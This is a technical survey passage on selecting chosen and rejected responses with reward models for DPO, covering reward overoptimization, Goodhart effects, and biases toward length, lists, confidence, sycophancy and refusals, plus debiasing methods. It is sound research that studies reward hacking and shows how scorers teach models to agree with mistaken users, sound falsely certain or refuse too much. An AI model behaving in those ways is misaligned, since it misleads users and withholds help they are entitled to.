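An LLM judge can follow instructions about what to value, and it makes different mistakes from a small reward model. In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o beat the 27B Skywork-Reward on both parts of PPE, on RMB and on RM-Bench, but lost on the other three benchmarks. Judges that reason at length before answering did better on hard questions. OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting scored 86.2% on JudgeBench, against 80.0% for the best standard version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

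Some benchmarks favor particular judges. GPT-4o scored highest in Zhou and colleagues' original RMB results, but GPT-4 had supplied the benchmark's labels. When three people compared 200 of the pairs, the labels matched human preferences 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

Wu and colleagues spread this risk over several judges. Fifteen language models answered each Chinese prompt, and a model drawn from a pool of eight scored the answers, though no model could score its own. The team kept only pairs at least 2 points apart on a 10-point scale. Three postgraduate students approved 90.8% of a sample of 240 pairs. That is much higher than the agreement on most public datasets, as one would expect for pairs with wide score gaps. But the students seem to have known which response was chosen, which could easily have raised the figure.

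A builder can check the tiers without relying on opinion by including prompts whose responses can be verified, such as mathematics problems, coding tasks with automated tests and prompts with checkable instructions. The builder then calculates the share of correct responses in each tier. If 70% of best-tier answers and 30% of worst-tier answers are right, the tiers contain real information about correctness, but if the shares are 52% and 48%, they contain very little.

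In PPE, when given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, the first 27B Skywork-Reward scored the correct one higher 63% of the time on competition mathematics, 59% on code and 53% on graduate-level science questions. The figures for ArmoRM were 71%, 54% and 57%. These prompts are hard by design, but the results suggest that tiers built from a single model's answers may be much noisier than tiers from a mixed pool. Checking responses against known answers also has limits, because a response can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and no program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful.

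For open-ended prompts, builders still need people to compare responses from neighbouring tiers, but the sample can be small. About 330 pairs are enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often people prefer the higher-tier response if the true figure is near 68%. Checking all four boundaries between five tiers would take roughly 1,300 comparisons. Giving some pairs to several people lets the builder separate the reward model's errors from ordinary disagreement between people.

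### When the judge shares the scorer's tastes

A test with an LLM judge can hide a scorer's errors if the judge has the same ones. Suppose the score is $s = q + t + e$, where $q$ is quality, $t$ is a taste unrelated to quality, such as a liking for bullet points, and $e$ is noise. The judge's rating is $j = q + \lambda t + e'$, so $\lambda$ measures how far it shares that taste. If all these parts are independent, choosing responses with higher scores raises the judge's average rating in proportion to

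$$\operatorname{Var}(q) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}(t)$$

A judge that doesn't share the reward model's taste at all has $\lambda = 0$ and measures only the gain in quality. If the judge shares the taste fully, and taste and quality vary equally, the apparent gain is twice as large. To a judge that shares the taste, higher tiers would appear to train better models even if quality didn't vary.

AlpacaEval 2 is open to this problem because its judge is built on GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 labelled about a tenth of the first Skywork-Reward's training pairs. ArmoRM, whose preferences may be similar to GPT-4's, labelled most of the rest. The length correction removes a shared preference for length but not any other shared preferences. The problem is more direct in *COIG-P*, where GPT-4o was one of the eight models that scored the training pairs and also judged the models trained on them.

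GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and coding tests largely avoid any taste that the reward model and an LLM judge may share, because they compare answers with a key or run a program. Djuhera and colleagues relied on tests of this kind, which makes their comparison of datasets more convincing than one based on an LLM judge. In the five-tier experiment on UltraFeedback, improving the chosen responses added only about 1 point on GSM8K and IFEval, against 10.7 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge. The difference could come from shared taste or from real improvements in conversation that a mathematics test can't detect.

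Human votes can separate those two explanations better than another automatic test, although votes and reward model scores may reflect some of the same preferences. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena ratings for style, reward models' accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings slightly less well, while their accuracy on known answers predicted them as well as before. With about 2,000 votes per model, the ratings had margins of error of roughly 10 points, equal to 1.4 percentage points in the chance of winning a vote. A similar vote on models trained with low-tier and best-tier chosen responses would be precise enough to show whether people notice most of the 10.7-point gain.

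## What happens when extreme scores are picked

A response can reach the best tier because it is good or because the scorer made a lucky error about it, and the score alone doesn't show which. The noise model does give an average, though. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \rho^2\,(s - \mu)$$

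where $\mu$ is the average for the prompt and $\rho^2$ is the reliability. Only that fraction of a lead in score is a lead in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and call the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

| Responses in the pool | Top response's lead in score | Lead in quality, reliability 0.8 | Lead in quality, reliability 0.5 | Lead in quality, reliability 0.2 |
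|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 2.20 | 1.37 | 0.55 |

At a reliability of 0.5, the highest-scoring of five responses leads the average by 1.16 standard deviations in score but by only 0.58 in quality, measured in the same units. Choosing from the same five responses by quality directly would give a lead of 0.82, so choosing by score achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

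The worst tier is better than its scores suggest, for the same reason. The tiers keep their order but are closer together than they appear. Pan and colleagues' best and worst UltraFeedback responses scored 7.6 points apart on average. At a reliability of 0.5, the difference in quality would be 3.8 points. The shrinkage may also vary between kinds of prompt. If reliability is 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.2 for poems, the same lead in score corresponds to a difference in quality four times as large for arithmetic as for poems.

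### Larger pools and wild errors

With normally distributed noise, the top score in a larger pool overstates the response's quality more, but the response is still better than the top pick from a smaller pool. This no longer holds if the errors have heavier tails than quality, meaning that very large errors are more common than very good responses.

Suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly, except that it adds a huge bonus of varying size to a random 1% of responses. The responses with a bonus outscore all the others, but their quality is only average.

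| Responses in the pool | Chance that the top response has a bonus | Top response's average lead in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.11 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.53 |
| 60 | 45% | 1.27 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.37 |

The builder would see the top score climb with every increase in the pool, while the best tier got worse after about 20 responses.

Real reward models may not make errors like this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found that the reward models it tested had light-tailed scores, and it proves that light-tailed errors don't cause such a decline if they are independent of quality. It suspects that the errors do depend on quality, and gives an example. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and there are no errors on any others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the very high scores go to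 middling responses. (The paper says that their expected quality tends to zero, the average, as the score rises. It should tend to 1, because the better middling responses need less luck to get a high score. Either way, an extreme score stops being a sign of an excellent response.)

A theoretical result also suggests that heavy tails are less dangerous for selection than for reinforcement learning. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that picking the best of $n$ responses can raise the expected reward by at most the order of $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where a smaller $\theta$ means heavier tails. This bound grows slowly with $n$, and the paper concludes that best-of-$n$ selection avoids the severe form of the problem. But a limit on how far the reward can rise doesn't guarantee that the selected response is good.

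### A larger reward model in place of people

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy so hard that results on the real goal get worse. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and kept 10% of these for testing. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. For each size of response pool, they picked the response with the highest proxy score and looked up its gold score.

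The gold score first rose and then fell, along a curve of the form

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far picking the best of $n$ moves the responses away from what the model normally writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve based on pools of up to 1,000 responses, and it still fit when they tested it with 60,000.

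If a proxy's curve peaks at $d = 2$, the best pool size is about 150 responses. The usual pool of five already gives 70% of the possible gain, while a pool of 60,000 gives only 66%.

A larger proxy or more training data generally gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance, and four passes over the same data helped no more than one. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$. A builder with a stronger model can therefore expect less benefit at about the same risk.

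Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, because under that formula expected quality always rises with the score. The proxies must also have had errors that became more harmful at high scores. However, the experiment provides no direct evidence about human preferences. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, and the gold model's labels contained no random disagreement. Both facts probably made its preferences easier to learn than human ones.

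Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies, built on Qwen3, have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 responses. They also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

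$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards.
- $K$ is the KL divergence, or $d^2$, which is roughly $\log n - 1$ for a large pool.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer.
- $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

A larger pool can help only up to the limit set by the training data. That limit rises very slowly with the number of training comparisons, $M$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%.

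For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted this proxy slightly better. There is strong evidence that returns diminish, but the exact formula is less certain. The team also used the gold scores to find the best pool size for each proxy, which a dataset builder can't do.

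These experiments measure the selected response, not a model trained on it. In Xiao and colleagues' DPO runs, one model's performance already fell between 20 and 60 samples, but the lowest-scoring response seems to have caused much of the drop.

### Length, lists and jargon

Random scoring errors mix responses of different quality within each tier. Systematic errors are worse because they put thousands of responses that share a feature into the best tier.

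In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five such features with a rewording test. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, they should have differed mainly in that feature. The team gave the pairs to four reward models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data, one built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as Pan and colleagues' oracle. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

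The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Lists were the smaller problem because people liked them too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of those pairs. For jargon and vague answers, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

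With 100 pairs per feature, each of these figures could easily be off by several points. Each pair also exaggerates one feature on purpose, so the results show which features the reward models respond to, but not how often those features change a ranking in an ordinary pool.

The preference for lists also appears in the training data. When only one response in a Skywork pair had list-like structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these choices as human preferences, but ArmoRM labelled nearly three quarters of that dataset, so some of the preferences may come from ArmoRM instead.

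Newer scorers can have the opposite problem with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of 171 and a padded correct one of 477. An older model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at telling the two short answers apart, but usually picked the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes preferring the short wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. A builder can't tell whether a modern scorer favours long or short answers without testing it.

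### Confidence, flattery and refusals

Reward models also penalise expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to questions from four benchmarks. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer had this opening. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. In a tier dataset, a correct but cautious answer could therefore become the rejected response, and DPO would train the model to sound certain.

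To test for sycophancy, the team added the user's suggested answer to each question. They used only questions the reward model got right without the suggestion, so a wrong choice couldn't be due to an inability to answer the question.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
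| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, but a user's mistaken suggestion changed its answer on nearly a third of the questions it otherwise got right.

Flattering language is different from agreeing with a false claim. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. LLM judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing a reward model with an LLM judge could therefore make the bias toward flattery worse.

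Refusals need a separate check because ranking them wrongly affects whether the trained model helps at all. If a scorer favours refusals on harmless prompts, they fill the best tier and the model will refuse too much. If it ranks refusals too low on harmful prompts, the model will learn to comply. The first Skywork-Reward gives some reason to worry, since its developers kept only the adversarial safety pairs that an early version already ranked correctly. Counting the refusals in each tier, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, would quickly reveal either problem.

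### Values and writing styles

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers came from lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (success, skill) and "communion" (love, friendship). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43).

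The ten words that Gemma-based reward models scored highest included, on average, five about communion and none about agency. For Llama-based reward models, the averages were 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. The word probabilities of Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern before the models were turned into reward models. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data and found the difference hard to remove.

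The two original Skywork-Reward models share their training data, but one is built on Llama and the other on Gemma, so switching between them may change which values the responses in the best tier express. One-word answers are an extreme test, though, and the effect on the ranking of full responses could be much smaller.

Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 responses from 24 language models and measured how typical each response was of ten well-known models, compared with the other models in the group. The correlation between score and typicality averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for certain models. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in the rankings. The Skywork team suspected this kind of bias when it manually lowered ArmoRM's scores for two datasets.

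### How a length bias reaches the trained model

Suppose the answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words. If score and length correlate at $r$ within the prompt, the highest-scoring of five answers is on average $2.33 \times r \times 100$ words longer than the lowest-scoring. A correlation of 0.5 gives a difference of 116 words.

Fein and colleagues measured this correlation for their five reward models, using 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. Its average size was only 0.10, which gives a difference of 23 words. That looks harmless, but DPO can amplify it. Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal DPO solution shows by how much. If the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses follow normal curves with the same spread as the model's own answers, and their averages differ by $\delta$ words, the trained model's average length moves by

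$$\frac{\delta}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 23 words becomes an increase of 230 at the ideal solution. Training normally stops long before that point, so the real increase should be much smaller, though in the same direction. DPO can still overshoot its examples by a wide margin, as in the experiment where training on pairs of three headings against two produced a model that wrote 81.

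The builder might not notice if training makes answers longer, because the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 removes much of the advantage of longer answers and doesn't show how long they are. Comparing the average answer length before and after training is a simple extra check.

### Matching lengths and correcting scores

The most direct remedy is to pair responses of about the same length. The difference $\delta$ is then close to zero, so DPO has no length preference to amplify. However, this leaves fewer pairs, with smaller score gaps. If lengths are normally distributed, only about 14% of random pairs differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation in length, or on average 1.4 of the 10 pairs that five responses can form. Their average score gap would be about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 between the best and worst of five.

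A builder who wants to keep the widest gaps can instead correct the scores by estimating how much each extra word adds and subtracting it. The estimate has to come from comparing responses to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts, the four newer reward models ended up favouring short answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. When the team used the corrected scores to pick the best of many responses, the length-controlled win rate improved for two reward models and fell for two.

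Fein and colleagues propose a correction inside the reward model. They average the network's internal activations for padded correct answers and for concise ones, take the difference as a "length direction" $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1, and remove it from each activation $\mathbf{h}$ before the model computes the score:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

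Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. This reduced the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, best-of-64 accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, which the team does not consider a meaningful loss because it had allowed for a drop of up to 5 points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects scores for five style features, including length and number of paragraphs, without retraining the reward model.

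The same method works less well for other biases. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. For sycophancy, the correction couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The reward can't simply be independent of the user's opinion, because the user is often correct.

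Any correction also needs a test on pairs in which the longer response is worse. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from human comparisons by keeping pairs in which people clearly preferred the shorter response and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A scorer that still relies on length will misrank most of these pairs. Pairs in which people preferred the longer response would reveal overcorrection.

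### Biases that move elsewhere

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with scores from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, and subtracted up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

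The team thinks a length penalty removes cautious phrases first because they take up space and lower the score. That is plausible, but the penalty was also very harsh. An answer 100 tokens longer had to score 8 points higher to offset it, and even 3 points is a large lead on a Bradley-Terry scale. A milder penalty might have done much less harm. The experiment also used reinforcement learning, which optimizes against the corrected score repeatedly, whereas building a DPO dataset applies selection once.

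Correcting for length could also affect sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty would tend to favour them. However, sycophancy didn't measurably increase in the reinforcement learning experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out this kind of shift. They construct four cases that differ only in the language model being trained. The same correction gets identical results in all four on every such test, even if the test includes the true reward. After training, the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, and moves the bias elsewhere or removes useful information in the remaining two. Of 30 published corrections they reviewed,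 none came with enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

Before training on a tier dataset, a builder can compare the chosen and rejected responses on several features together, including length, lists, stated confidence and agreement with the user. After training, the builder can measure the same features in the model's own answers to see whether any have increased unexpectedly.

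### Better training data for the scorer

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by training the reward models further on thousands of examples in which the rejected response contained padding, jargon or vagueness. To make each example, they took a pair in which neither response contained the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one.

After training, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had rewarded lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training them to penalize both moved them further from human preferences. The method therefore requires first comparing the reward model with people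 to find which features it overvalues.

### Several scorers at once

Averaging several reward models removes the errors they don't share. Let $V_q$ be the variance in quality, $V_{\text{shared}}$ the variance of the errors that all the scorers have in common, and $V_{\text{own}}$ the variance of each scorer's own errors. The average of $k$ scorers then has reliability

$$\rho_k^2 = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_{\text{shared}} + V_{\text{own}}/k}$$

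If scorers each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, averaging four of them raises reliability to 0.8. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging four raises it only to 0.62, and adding more scorers can't raise it above 0.67. If all of the error variance is shared, averaging doesn't improve reliability.

An uncertainty penalty lowers a response's score when the scorers disagree about it. This works well against large random errors. In the example with random bonuses, if four scorers gave their bonuses independently, the lowest of the four scores would contain a bonus for only one response in 100 million. But if every scorer overrates confident answers, the scorers agree and the penalty doesn't correct the error. It may even help those answers by lowering the scores of more unusual ones.

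Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization, though one study concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Liu and colleagues saw no such benefit when they filtered pairs with a combination of the two original Skywork-Reward models, which shared their training data. Different base models matter as well as different data, since Christian and colleagues repeatedly found the same bias in Llama-based scorers.

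### Stopping short of the top

A builder can also avoid picking the highest-scoring response. In the example with random bonuses, the highest-scoring of 200 responses is only 0.37 standard deviations above average quality. The fifth-highest is about 2 standard deviations above, because it usually ranks just below the few responses that score highest because of a bonus.

The measured benefit is much smaller. With 200 responses per prompt, Xiao and colleagues paired the response nearest $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the one nearest $\mu - 2\sigma$, which gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2, about 3 points above the usual rule. Most of that improvement seems to come from avoiding the lowest response, since also avoiding the highest one added only 1.6 points in the 400-sample test. Avoiding the highest response also doesn't correct a reward model's consistent preference for a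 style, which affects a response two standard deviations above the mean almost as much as the highest one.

### Scoring again after each round

Builders who train in several rounds can sample and score new responses each time. This keeps the pool up to date, which matters because a scorer may make different mistakes on the new model's answers. But if the scorer stays the same, any stable bias affects the selection again in every round. For example, if the scorer favors length and the model has started to write slightly longer answers, the scorer picks the longer ones from a pool that is already longer than before.

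Relabelling some of the new responses by hand and retraining the scorer on them would address the bias itself. Skywork-Reward-V2 gained a lot from human-labelled examples, which suggests that this could be worth the effort, but the gain was in the scorer's own benchmark results, not in a language model trained on its choices.

Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one bias per round can go wrong too, because a correction may create the next bias to fix. They recommend testing each corrected scorer with at least two language models, either by selecting the best of several responses or by a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.
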